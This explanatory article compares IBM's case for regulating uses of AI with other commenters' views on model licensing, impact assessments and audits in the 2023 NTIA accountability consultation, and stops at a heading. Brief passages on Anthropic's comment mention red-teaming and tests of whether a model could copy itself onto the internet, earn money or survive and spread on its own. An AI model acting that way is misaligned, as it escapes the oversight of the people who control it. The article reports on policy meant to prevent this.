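# IBM's 2023 comments to the NTIA on AI accountability policy

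## The 2023 consultation and IBM's place in it

In the spring of 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comments on artificial intelligence (AI) accountability. Accountability here means that those who build or use AI must show that it deserves trust and face consequences when it does not. NTIA took comments for sixty days in docket NTIA-2023-0005. IBM responded, as did other companies, trade groups, advocates, academics and more than a thousand private citizens. IBM argued publicly that spring that the law should regulate particular uses of AI, such as decisions on credit or jobs, rather than the technology itself. Others wanted the government to license the most powerful models. NTIA published its recommendations in March 2024.

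### What NTIA asked

NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, and most of its work concerns broadband and radio spectrum. It does not regulate AI companies. A request for comment is an agency's published list of questions that anyone may answer, and it makes no law. NTIA attached no draft regulation to this one and promised only to use the answers in writing a report. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research center that favored market-based accountability, noted in its own comment that NTIA could not impose binding rules and that its report would have only persuasive value. Still, NTIA (2023) expected the comments to inform the Biden administration's wider approach to AI. A company that filed was trying to shape advice about rules that Congress or another agency might later write.

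NTIA published its notice in the Federal Register on April 13, 2023, with comments due June 12. The notice contained 34 numbered questions, and commenters could choose which to answer. NTIA wanted to know what audits, assessments and certifications are good for, which existing schemes work, what records companies should keep, and what government should require or pay for. It asked in question 26 whether the lack of a federal AI law was a barrier to accountability, and in question 28 what audits cost and who should pay for them. It also warned in the notice that a narrow audit can create a "false sense" of assurance, and that auditors may lack training, standards or access to the system they are examining.

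For a company in IBM's position, the questions about where duties should fall mattered most. In question 15, NTIA described a supply chain in which customers use AI systems in ways the builders had not envisioned, and asked where along that chain accountability efforts should focus. Question 17 asked how measures should vary with "the risk of the technology and/or of the deployment context," which allowed for either basis or both. Before the Senate a month later, IBM emphasized the context, while OpenAI emphasized the technology.

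*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), NTIA's report on the consultation, describes the request as having covered regulatory requirements "such as audits or licensing," but the word licensing appears in none of the 34 questions. The nearest is question 18, on whether AI systems, especially riskier ones, should carry quality assurance certifications when they are released. Unlike such a certification, a license is permission without which a product cannot be put on the market. Commenters who wrote about licensing in June were probably responding to the Senate hearing in May at least as much as to NTIA's questions.

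### The terms of the debate

NTIA noted in its 2023 Federal Register notice that officials and scholars used "assessment" and "audit" without standard definitions, though they often called a company's own review an assessment and an outsider's review an audit.

Suppose a software company builds a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it to choose cashiers. The software company is the developer and the supermarket chain is the deployer. A firm that builds such a tool and uses it on its own applicants is both. If the chain studies which applicants the program could unfairly reject, and writes down what it found and what it did about it, it has done an impact assessment. If an outside firm tests the program instead, that is an independent evaluation. NTIA compared this to a financial audit, which makes outsiders trust a company's accounts more because someone else has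 checked them. New York City had already passed a law requiring bias audits of certain automated hiring tools.

The ranking program may run on a foundation model, a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The same model might draft letters for a law office or answer a shop's customers. Model licensing would require the company that trains the foundation model to get a government permit to develop or release it, however the supermarket, law office or shop planned to use it.

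In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary federal guidance on finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI. NTIA took its definition of an AI system from the framework, along with a list of the traits that make a system trustworthy, including safety, reliability, privacy, transparency and the management of harmful bias.

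### The Senate hearing of May 16

Just under four weeks before the comments were due, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of current AI systems. The hearing had no formal connection to NTIA's docket.

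Altman made the licensing proposal. In his opening statement, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript from the same day, he suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities." When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for concrete reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses, safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold would be. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he would prefer to define the threshold by dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He was thinking of future systems, and told Senator Mazie Hirono that what models could do in 2023 did not call for a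 licensing agency.

Marcus proposed something close to licensing, a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration applies to medicines. A company would have to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before releasing it to a hundred million people. A monitoring agency would watch products already in use and could recall them.

Montgomery proposed a different plan, based on rules for risky uses and on impact assessments, and her prepared remarks did not propose licensing models. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country should have an agency to regulate the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." When he asked whether companies should need a license to produce these tools, she replied, "Some of them potentially, yes," and returned to the need to define risks first. She told Senator Christopher Coons that she did not want to slow down action on present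 risks, and that existing regulators had already said they could act in their own fields. Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized, nimble agency. She said, "Oh, absolutely," but then spoke mainly of giving Congress the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI.

These answers were less opposed to a new regulator than the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *ChatGPT chief calls for AI rules* suggests, which contrasted Montgomery with Altman and Marcus, who supported one. But they were short replies to leading questions, and nothing in her written statement matches them. The senators did not treat her as having changed her position either. After her exchange with Graham, Hirono spoke of two witnesses who wanted a licensing scheme, and after her exchange with Booker, Senator Peter Welch still counted two of the three in favor of an agency. It seems that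 IBM entered the last weeks of the comment period preferring existing regulators, and that its witness had not ruled out licensing in every case.

Welch also asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman worried about slowing American industry while China moved ahead, and about burdens that a company like his could handle but a start-up could not. Marcus feared that large companies would capture the regulator and use it to keep small rivals out. Montgomery said the risk was failing to hold companies accountable for the harm they were already causing.

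### Who answered

Four days after the deadline, NTIA reported roughly 1,447 written comments. Its 2024 report counted over 1,440 unique comments and said that an employee had read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, and about 175 came from organizations or people writing on their behalf. NTIA's published percentages refer to this smaller group: 48% industry (including trade associations), 37% nonprofit advocacy, and 15% academic and other research bodies. Industry therefore supplied around 84 comments, or about 6% of all those submitted.

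Other counts differ a little. Imbue, a company that had itself filed a comment, analyzed the docket in *Where are the good policy ideas?* It started with the official list of 1,476 documents and removed duplicates, throwaway remarks and deleted entries, which left about 1,450. It then sorted the commenters by its own reading of the information they had submitted.

| Commenters | NTIA | Imbue |
|---|---|---|
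| Individuals | about 1,250 | 1,262 |
| Organizations | about 175 | 186 |
| Industry, with trade groups | 48% of organizations | 83 (45%) |
| Nonprofits | 37% of organizations | 76 (41%) |
| Academic and research bodies | 15% of organizations | 27 (15%) |

The percentages in Imbue's column are calculated from its raw counts and exclude a congressman and the Senate Judiciary Committee, which Imbue listed separately. Sorting the comments is difficult partly because some people submitted an organization's comment under their own names. Imbue tried to identify these and move them to the right group. The two counts differ only slightly, and in both, industry was the largest institutional group but not a majority.

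Imbue's analysis lists IBM among 27 corporations whose comments in the docket mentioned NIST, along with Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Since so many companies of every size mentioned NIST, this alone does little to set IBM apart.

### What IBM sold, and to whom

Montgomery's written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), described a company that sells to other businesses. Its clients used AI to run supply chains, modernize electricity grids and protect financial networks from fraud. IBM did not run a popular chatbot in 2023. Its established product line was Watson, named after the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* On May 9, a week before the hearing, IBM announced watsonx, a platform for offering foundation models to business customers. Montgomery also told the senators, according to Hendrix's transcript, that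 IBM had released open-source software toolkits for problems such as bias.

In the consultation's terms, IBM was largely a developer and its customers were deployers, so it had a commercial interest in the answer to question 15. For example, when a bank uses an IBM model to help decide on loans, a law that regulates the use puts the first duty on the bank, which must assess how its lending system affects applicants. Licensing the model would instead put the first duty on IBM, before it has any customers. In separate comments to NIST, IBM had already made an argument that suits developers. It said that many of the most significant risks depend on the use, and that developers have trouble managing risks that appear far downstream, which may well be true.

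IBM's positions did not all serve its own interest, though. A bank with a legal duty to assess its lending system would demand documents and test results from its supplier, and Montgomery's written statement went further and asked Congress to require developers to disclose technical information about their models and training data. Altman's licensing plan might not have affected IBM, because he wanted the regulatory pressure on the small group of leading companies and named only OpenAI and Google. Stricter rules on assessment could even have brought IBM some business, because it already had tools for testing and documenting AI systems.

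IBM was also represented indirectly in the docket by BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group for companies that sell software to other businesses. BSA separately filed its *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy* with NTIA.

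## IBM's case for regulating uses of AI

IBM's comment is in docket NTIA-2023-0005, but searches do not turn up its text. Three other statements are the best guides to what IBM probably told NTIA: a policy paper from January 2020, Montgomery's prepared testimony of May 16, 2023, and the written answers she sent to senators on June 5, a week before the comment deadline. In all three, IBM argued for "precision regulation," its name for rules that target specific harms and fall on whoever is best able to prevent them. IBM probably did not change its position in that last week, though the comment may have differed in detail and emphasis.

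### Where the idea came from

Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, presented the idea in January 2020 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, along with a new in-house think tank, the IBM Policy Lab. CIO Dive reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called for AI regulation two days earlier, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at Davos that the world should not wait for the technology to mature before regulating it. Bias was a central concern for IBM. In *The next frontier in tech policy*, Brody and Carville (2020) described IBM's plan as a push for business to help government develop anti-bias rules.

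The lab's directors, Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, wrote *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. The paper divided companies into "providers," which contribute research and tools, and "owners," which train, control or operate the models that businesses use. These categories resemble the developers and deployers of the NTIA debate, except that IBM counted companies that train models as owners. That made sense for a bank that trained a credit model on its own records, but it fits less well with a foundation model, which one company trains and thousands of others use. IBM published the paper almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and by 2023 Montgomery spoke of developers and deployers instead.

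IBM also cited a poll in which 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation of technology, while fewer than 10% in either region supported broad regulation. The poll is weak evidence because IBM did not give the wording of the questions, and most people would favor regulation described as precise.

### The proposal, step by step

In 2020, IBM wanted every company that provides or owns an AI system to begin with a quick assessment of the harm the system could do. The company would consider what the system is for, who will use it, how much it does without human involvement, and how heavily people will rely on the result. A low-risk system might need nothing more, but for a high-risk system the company would have to do a detailed assessment and keep records that an outsider could audit.

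By 2023 IBM no longer left it to companies alone to sort AI uses by risk. Montgomery wanted clear guidance on which uses are inherently high-risk, so that a company building a tool for a particular purpose would know which requirements apply. She suggested judging risk partly by how large a harm could be and how likely it is. Her examples of riskier uses included law enforcement and decisions on credit, housing and employment. Her example of a low-risk use was a chatbot that recommends restaurants.

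For high-risk uses, companies would have to carry out impact assessments and attest that they had done so. The assessments would show how their systems perform on tests for bias and how else the systems could affect the public. The deployer would then keep monitoring and retesting the system. IBM did not want Congress to write the tests. In 2020 it argued that companies could test for bias by following agreed standards, without new and cumbersome requirements specific to AI, and it named NIST as a body that could bring people together to write those standards. IBM (2022) later called the first draft of NIST's risk framework "very much on the right trajectory."

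IBM would also require companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can talk to a real person instead. Montgomery offered IBM's own AI Factsheets, which she compared to nutrition labels, as an example of the technical disclosure that developers would have to make. In 2020 IBM had focused on disclosing a system's purpose and had said that companies need not reveal source code or trade secrets. Montgomery neither repeated nor withdrew that limit in her testimony.

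Each duty would fall on the company best equipped to fix the problem. Montgomery (2023) applied this principle in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* when Senator Richard Durbin asked how to protect children from AI. She answered that rules should target the companies deploying systems that interact with people, and that Congress should pass a federal privacy law.

In the same answers, she asked for a way to find gaps in existing law, meaning direct harms to consumers that no current regulator has the power to remedy. On this view, Congress would legislate where no agency could act. It would not need a separate AI law to forbid discrimination in lending, for example, because banking regulators can already act against it.

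In the June answers, IBM made two more requests that do not appear in the earlier documents. It wanted federal law to override state laws on similar concerns, which would give companies one set of rules instead of as many as fifty. It also wanted agencies to enforce the rules and opposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue a company for breaking them. The table compares the three statements, and its June column covers Montgomery's list of seven recommendations. A dash means IBM did not include the point there.

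| Proposal | IBM, January 2020 | Montgomery, May 2023 | Montgomery, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules for riskier uses | yes | yes | yes |
| Guidance naming the high-risk uses | – | yes | yes |
| Assessments for high-risk uses | yes | yes | yes |
| Disclosure to consumers | yes | yes | yes |
| A lead AI ethics official in each company | yes | yes | – |
| Liability protection for companies that certify to standards | yes | – | – |
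| A way to find gaps in existing law | – | – | yes |
| Federal law overriding state laws | – | – | yes |
| Enforcement by agencies, without private lawsuits | – | – | yes |

### IBM's reasons against licensing models

In her prepared testimony, Montgomery called it "a serious error" to regulate AI "in a vacuum" instead of regulating its applications. This argument was broader than an objection to licensing models, which the testimony does not mention. She told the senators that a worker can use the same wrench to assemble a desk or an airplane, but the rules for those products depend mainly on what people do with them, not on the wrench. She argued that rules for the technology itself would arbitrarily hinder innovation and limit its benefits, while rules for uses would last longer because they would cover any application, including ones that depend on unforeseen technical developments. She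 also rejected a six-month pause in AI development, arguing that current systems are "within our control today."

These arguments all count against licensing AI models as well. IBM addressed licensing more explicitly in a separate statement, which IT-Online published under the slogan "Regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms." It compared AI to semiconductors, arguing that the United States has never licensed the invention of new chips and instead regulates when, where and how people use them, which has helped both innovation and accountability. The statement's date is uncertain and may be later than the NTIA comment. There is no direct evidence that IBM used the chip comparison in June 2023, or that it mentioned licensing to NTIA at all. Montgomery's June 5 list of recommended rules does not mention licensing, though three weeks earlier she had told Senator Graham that some AI tools might need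 a license.

The wrench analogy would suggest stricter regulation than IBM proposed. Nobody needs a permit to make a wrench, but an airplane needs government certification before it can carry passengers. By the same logic, finished AI systems would need government approval for dangerous uses. Montgomery instead asked companies to assess their high-risk systems and attest that they had done so, without waiting for a regulator's permission.

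The wrench analogy also assumes that a model is harmless until someone puts it to a risky use. That is reasonable for a model that drafts emails. But Altman wanted licenses for models that might help people create biological agents, and a model like that is dangerous whatever its developer intended it for. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the analogy still holds for the most capable models.

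### One model, two employers

Suppose an architecture firm uses a language model to summarize its meetings, and a delivery company uses the same model to read 1,000 job applications and choose 50 people to interview.

The architecture firm would have very few obligations under IBM's plan. In its first assessment, the firm would find that the model might record a wrong deadline, but that people who attended the meeting could correct it. The firm would therefore probably not need a full impact assessment. The developer would still have to disclose how the model performs and what data it was trained on, since Montgomery did not limit that duty to high-risk uses.

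At the delivery company, a mistake could keep someone from getting a job. Recruiters may never look at the 950 rejected applications, so they would rely on the model almost completely. Before using it, the company would have to test whether, for example, the model picks equally qualified men and women at the same rate, then write up the assessment and attest to it. It would have to tell applicants about the model, be able to explain the model's recommendations, keep auditable records, and retest the model as new applicants arrive. As IBM had stressed in 2020, discrimination law would apply in full whether a person or a program made the decision.

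The company could not do all of this alone. Goodman noted in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), NTIA's account of the consultation, that an employer may need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants, and how the system's design guards against bias. The developer has that information, and IBM's disclosure duty would give the employer some of it. IBM also wanted testing both before sale and after deployment, and regarded testing as a shared responsibility. But the developer of a general model may not know that a delivery company is using it to choose drivers. If the developer sold a finished screening product instead, it could test that product for bias itself, and IBM's principle would put more of the work on the developer.

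Now suppose that the model also needs a license. A regulator would examine it before either employer could use it, and might find dangers that neither employer would think to look for, such as help with making weapons. If something went wrong later, the regulator could withdraw the model from both. But a license would tell the regulator little about whether the delivery company treats applicants fairly, because that depends on the job, the company's instructions to the model and the people who apply. The architecture firm, meanwhile, might pay more or wait longer for a tool that only summarizes meetings. (If the license applied only above a high threshold of capability, as Altman suggested, this model might not need one.)

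The example supports IBM's view that requiring licenses for AI models would not remove the need for rules on how they are used. It does not show that those rules would make licensing unnecessary, and Congress could adopt both.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

Suppose managers at the architecture firm start using the meeting summaries to decide whom to promote. The model has not changed, but the firm is now using it for employment decisions, which IBM considered high-risk. IBM's rules would cover the new use, as Montgomery argued they should, but the rules would work only if the firm noticed the change and did a new assessment.

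Other unforeseen uses are harder for IBM's plan to handle. Official guidance may not list a new use yet, and the search for gaps in existing law could take years. A duty to write an impact assessment would not stop someone who uses a chatbot to commit fraud, since that person is already breaking the law. A flaw in a foundation model can also affect every business that builds on it. A thousand employers might each test their hiring systems, find the same bias and try to work around it, even though the developer could correct it once in the model.

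Under IBM's principle that each duty belongs to the company best equipped to fix the harm, the developer of a foundation model would have to correct the model's flaws. This duty would go beyond the disclosure and testing that IBM described, and it could justify some rules for models even without licensing.

Licensing also requires regulators to predict a model's risks. Goodman pointed out that nobody can identify every risk before deployment, and that a business may fine-tune a model, training it further in ways that reduce or increase its dangers. A regulator who tested the model before release would not know how people would later use it.

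IBM also relied on the courts. Altman had told the senators that AI needed a new framework for liability. Montgomery disagreed, except perhaps in a few novel situations, and argued that the common law, which judges develop case by case, could settle most questions about who should pay for harm. She also opposed extending Section 230 to AI. That 1996 law protects online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Without this protection, a developer would have more reason to worry about what customers do with its model. But courts usually act after the harm, and a rejected applicant would have to discover that a model was involved before suing.

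### Companies that assess themselves

A company that assesses its own system has reasons to be lenient, because a bad result could delay a product or lose a customer. In IBM's 2020 version, the temptation is greatest at the first step, since a company that rates its system as low-risk avoids most of the later work. Official guidance on high-risk uses would help. If the government had already listed hiring as high-risk, the delivery company could not call its hiring system low-risk, though it could still choose tests that the system was likely to pass.

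IBM proposed several partial checks on companies' self-assessments. A company would have to attest to its assessment, and an agency could ask for the records and presumably punish a false statement. In 2020, IBM also suggested protecting companies from some liability if they certified that they followed globally recognized standards. This would add an outside measure, but a weak standard would protect companies that had done little.

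Montgomery emphasized internal governance and wanted every company active in AI to have a lead ethics official and an ethics board, by law if necessary. IBM's own board, which she co-chaired, had been central to the decision to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition products. IBM did give up a product, but this is its own account of its conduct, and other companies' boards might be weaker. She also expected customers to "vote with their wallets" against irresponsible companies. The delivery company can choose another supplier, but its job applicants have no say in which model processes their applications.

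None of the three statements would require an outside audit of a high-risk system, though IBM wanted records that an outsider could audit. Goodman concluded from the comments that the riskiest systems may need independent evaluation, and that a company's own assessment is a useful starting point for the outside evaluator. The lack of an audit requirement matters more because IBM also opposed private lawsuits. A rejected applicant could still sue the delivery company under existing discrimination law, but not for skipping its impact assessment. Only an agency could act on that, and it would need enough staff and technical knowledge to request the assessment and judge its quality.

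## Where other commenters agreed and disagreed with IBM

Many of the companies that answered NTIA agreed with IBM that AI rules should be stricter where the possible harm is greater. Imbue found 52 corporate comments in the docket, 20 of which used the term "risk-based." Others recommended the same approach in different words, including Microsoft, which wrote of "risk management." Imbue did not name the 20 companies, but IBM's public statements would fit easily with their comments.

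Of the 20, only Imbue itself opposed the approach. It argued that risk-based regulation favors impact assessments and companies' internal controls at the expense of individual rights and tort liability, which lets people sue over harm they suffer. Imbue thought that a company would be more careful if it had to answer for the consequences of its products than if it had to pass an audit. In its own comment to NTIA, Imbue added that governments should not defer to industry on rules meant to restrain it.

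This objection applies only partly to IBM, which opposed private lawsuits over breaches of new AI rules but expected courts to keep deciding who pays for harm under existing law. Congress could also require assessments and strengthen liability at the same time. Anthropic suggested in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) that carefully designed liability rules could penalize companies that fail to evaluate their systems and disclose the risks.

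Commenters who used the same language about risk sometimes disagreed. IBM measured risk mainly by how people use an AI system, while Anthropic put more weight on what a model can do. Some trade groups wanted risk-based measures to stay voluntary.

### Licensing the most capable models

Microsoft wanted the broadest licensing. In late May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, proposed that existing law handle most AI applications, much as IBM wanted, but that a new agency regulate foundation models. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that he singled out these models because developers can build so many kinds of applications on them. Companies would need licenses for the most powerful models and for the data centers that train and run them. Developers of advanced systems would also have to know who their customers are, as banks do.

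In June, Microsoft's comment to NTIA recommended licensing requirements for foundation models and infrastructure providers, along with a registry of high-risk AI systems, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*. In July, Microsoft (2023) listed support for licensing highly capable models among its voluntary commitments.

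OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) made a narrower proposal, supporting registration and licensing only for future generations of the most capable foundation models. Developers might have to register training runs that they expect to produce such models, so that policymakers could anticipate them. They might also need a license to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. To keep the license, they might have to assess the model's risks before deployment and adopt strong security. OpenAI pointed out that governments already license air travel, drug manufacturing and banking.

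A regulator would have to license the creation of a model before training, when nobody can test it yet, and so would have to rely on a forecast of what it will be able to do. OpenAI acknowledged that many questions about how to design licensing remained open. It also accepted part of IBM's argument, telling NTIA that its safety reports usually describe a whole system rather than just the model, because the effects depend partly on how and where people use it. But it thought that developers of the most advanced models have safety duties regardless of the use.

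Anthropic wanted developers to register large training runs confidentially with their own government before starting them, but its main recommendations did not include a license. It suggested a registration cutoff of about 10^26 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. It regarded computing power as a temporary measure until governments had good tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can design weapons or copy itself onto the internet and earn money. It also wanted to require outside experts to "red-team" advanced models before release by deliberately trying to make them behave dangerously.

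Registration gives a government information about a model but no power to block its release. Anthropic's plan for models that exceed a future risk threshold is closer to licensing. If such a model's safeguards were insufficient, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators, and could deploy the model only after someone had determined what safeguards it needed. Anthropic did not say whether a regulator would make the final decision.

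The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, supported licensing in its comment. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #12* described what a license might require. Before training a system, a company might have to protect its models against theft and prepare for incidents. After training, it might have to demonstrate that the system is safe, much as a drug company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration. The center's examples of systems that would need a license, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM, already existed, whereas OpenAI wanted to license only later generations.

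The center argued that licensing could reduce the pressure on companies to race ahead and cut corners on safety. IBM's plan would do little about that pressure, because a deployer's impact assessment covers only one use of an existing model. Anthropic warned that malicious actors could misuse a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Someone who stole the weights would ignore rules for deployers, so any protection against theft has to come from the developer.

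Opponents worried about the burden of getting permission. In *Google comes out against a ‘Department of A.I.’*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that regulators would treat new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent" and put them through costly certification. OpenAI wanted any new regulation to be narrow enough for all companies to compete fairly.

Anthropic's comment also contains good evidence against immediate licensing, although Anthropic did not use it that way. Anthropic told NTIA that no robust and comprehensive process existed for evaluating even current AI systems, and that many people outside the labs overestimated how mature the tests were. When red-teamers fail to get dangerous information out of a model, the model may still contain it. A licensing agency set up in 2023 would have had to use these tests to approve or reject models.

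IBM's approach would also have suffered from poor tests, though probably less. Anthropic described how eight researchers spent about six months building a set of questions to measure social bias in language models. Other developers still had to program the test themselves, because no working public version existed. A bank or employer assessing its own system would probably have fewer resources for this work, although it could at least test the system on the decisions it actually makes.

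BSA did not discuss licensing models. Its members included both IBM and Microsoft, which disagreed about it.

### Required assessments and outside audits

IBM and BSA took similar positions on impact assessments. BSA asked Congress to require them from both developers and deployers for high-risk uses. Companies would assess a system before launch and every year afterward, and again if its purpose or the type of data it uses changed materially.

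BSA wanted the assessments to stay confidential, arguing that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they expected to publish the results. Regulators could still request an assessment during an investigation, and a company could certify that it had done one, much as IBM proposed.

BSA also opposed mandatory third-party audits, and explained why in more detail than IBM had in its public statements. It said that AI auditors had too few common standards and no professional body to enforce ethical conduct, so a company could choose an auditor whose methods suited it. It also said that auditors might need access to trade secrets or personal data. BSA criticized New York City's hiring law on these grounds, and added that publishing selection rates could discourage people from applying to companies with low rates.

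These were real problems in 2023, but some also affect internal assessments, because a company that can choose a lenient auditor can also choose lenient tests for itself. BSA cited a report, co-published by its member Workday, that called impact assessments practical because they do not depend on technical standards. But without standards, a regulator would find it harder to tell a good assessment from a poor one.

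The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) preferred a voluntary process built on NIST's framework. It used language close to IBM's, asking regulators for an approach "based upon precision" that focuses on the most harmful uses. But IBM wanted Congress to require assessments, while the Chamber wanted Congress to pass a privacy law before acting on AI. The Chamber said an audit or assessment can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which could keep start-ups out of the market or push them into mergers. If governments did pass laws against algorithmic bias, it wanted a legal defense for companies that had tested their own systems and taken steps to fix the problems.

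Business Roundtable (2023), an association of more than 200 chief executives, also favored building on voluntary frameworks. It wanted policymakers to look for gaps in existing law before writing new rules, and to regulate applications of AI without imposing standards on the technology itself. IBM agreed with both points but had already concluded that high-risk uses needed some new legal duties.

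Several companies made similar arguments in comments that Imbue quoted. ADP, which sells payroll and human resources services, preferred self-regulation in the near term because formal requirements could quickly become outdated. Johnson & Johnson wanted regulators to encourage companies to find and fix errors, and to penalize them for what they found only if there was significant wrongdoing. Companies may stop looking for problems if they expect a fine for each one, but a voluntary program does not reach those that never look. BSA itself told NTIA that some companies would not address the risks without a federal law.

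Civil society groups wanted stronger obligations. In its *NTIA Request for Comment*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy called for mandatory impact assessments, audits and certifications throughout a system's life. It argued that these measures would have no meaningful effect without clear legal standards and remedies that people can enforce. The Center for American Progress presented its comment, *Developing Accountability Mechanisms for AI Systems Is Critical*, as advice on a national framework to make all AI safe and trustworthy, a wider aim than IBM's focus on high-risk uses.

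In a passage that Imbue quoted, Neil Richards, Woodrow Hartzog and Jordan Francis of the Cordell Institute at Washington University in St. Louis accepted that audits and assessments could help, but only if strong consumer and civil rights protections were in place. A company can complete every step of an assessment and still deploy a harmful system if no law forbids the harm. IBM could reply that discrimination law already forbids many of the harms it had in mind, and that it also supported a federal privacy law, so the dispute is partly about how much existing law covers.

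IBM and Senator Durbin also disagreed about who should be able to enforce the law. Durbin, writing for the Judiciary Committee, told NTIA that accountability must include possible civil liability under both state and federal law. He wanted lawmakers to consider strict liability in some cases, which would make a company pay for harm even if it had been careful. IBM wanted to leave enforcement of new AI rules to agencies.

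Anthropic agreed with the business groups that outside testing was immature, but it still wanted the government to make it mandatory. Since November 2022 it had worked with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether its model could survive and spread on its own. Anthropic reported that the outside testers relied heavily on its staff, which took a lot of the company's time and created a conflict of interest. It proposed funding better tests and building up independent red-teaming before making red-teaming a condition of release. BSA opposed mandatory audits under 2023 conditions, but those conditions might never improve if nobody has to pay for audits.

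Anthropic and BSA were also considering outside reviews of different things. BSA was mainly discussing high-risk uses such as hiring, while Anthropic wanted tests of the model itself. GovAI, a research organization, likewise devoted its comment to audits and assessments of foundation models. Testing a model and examining a particular use could each reveal problems that the other would miss.

### Developers, deployers and their regulators

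BSA divided duties between developers and deployers according to what each can know, reasoning that developers cannot see what their customers do with a system. Developers would document a system's limitations, its training data and the tests done before sale, and would give customers the information they need for their own assessments. Deployers would document their use of the system and monitor it afterward. This division fits IBM's principle for assigning duties.

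The reasoning works well for open-source models, which anyone can download and change. It is weaker when customers use a model through the developer's own service. OpenAI told NTIA that it used human reviewers and automated systems to find misuse and could suspend or ban users. Anthropic prohibited its customers from using its models for criminal justice decisions or to determine financial eligibility. A developer can therefore restrict some uses that IBM considered high-risk, though it may not detect every violation.

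The U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred voluntary measures, but it argued that developers should not be able to shift all responsibility to a deployer that uses a system as instructed. It said developers should have to supply instructions detailed enough for the deployer to test for bias, train its staff and provide human oversight. The Chamber also expected developers to pass the cost of audits on to deployers.

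Anthropic opposed making developers liable for every harm. It suggested dividing liability according to how much a customer had modified the model, how carefully the parties had vetted customers and users, and what the model was used for. In Senate testimony that September, Smith (2023) said that Microsoft wanted legislation to promote accountability in development and deployment. He also wanted "safety brakes" for highly capable models that control critical infrastructure.

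Google's position on regulators was closer to IBM's than Microsoft's was. Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" model in which NIST, the hub, would give technical guidance to the agencies that already oversee each sector. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* reported that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argued that AI would affect so many sectors that its regulators must understand each one in detail. A banking regulator, for example, already knows how lending works and would mainly need to learn about AI, while a new AI agency would have to learn about lending, medicine and every other field it regulated.

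The Chamber also wanted to rely on existing laws, but complained that so many agencies were consulting on AI that businesses struggled to give them useful information. It feared a patchwork of guidelines. Any plan that relies on many regulators has this problem, and Google's hub was one possible solution. Others wanted regulators to relax some existing rules. NTIA's *Increase federal government role*, part of its 2024 report, cites an American Legislative Exchange Council comment supporting regulatory "sandboxes," where companies can test products that would otherwise break the law.

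The table compares IBM's public statements with the positions of six other commenters. A dash means the commenter's position on licensing is unclear or it did not mention licensing.

| Commenter | Licensing of models | Assessments and tests | Duties and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | preferred rules for uses | required for high-risk uses | whoever can best fix the harm; existing regulators |
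| BSA | – | required for high-risk uses; no mandatory outside audits | developers and deployers; existing agencies and a new law |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | – | voluntary | shared; existing laws first |
| Google | – | focused on high-risk AI | sector regulators, guided by NIST |
| Microsoft | yes, also for infrastructure providers | wider use of assessments and red-teaming | both; new agency for foundation models |
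| OpenAI | yes, for the most capable future models | possible condition of a license | developers of those models; sector rules for uses |
| Anthropic | registration and a risk threshold | mandatory outside red-teaming | liability shared along the supply chain |

The difference between Google's and Microsoft's plans matters most for a general model that no single sector regulator oversees. If a developer were about to release a model that could help people make weapons, NIST could publish guidance but could not order a delay, because it is not a regulator. The new agency Microsoft proposed could refuse a license. IBM's reliance on existing regulators has the same weakness as Google's plan, unless one of them already has the necessary power or Congress grants it. Similarly, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group quoted by the Center for AI Safety, said that civil rights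 laws still apply to AI but may need changes because legislators wrote them without AI in mind. A new agency would have had difficulty finding people to test the models in 2023, because almost all experienced red-teamers worked for private AI labs, according to Anthropic.

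## NTIA's 2024 report and what followed

NTIA published its report on March 27, 2024, just over nine months after the comments closed. The agency agreed with IBM that rules should be stricter where the risk is greater, and that much of the risk depends on how people use AI. But in its public plan, IBM left companies to check their own riskiest systems, while NTIA wanted the government to require outside evaluation of some systems. NTIA also quoted IBM's comment, and the quotation is the best direct evidence of what IBM told the agency.

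### From information to consequences

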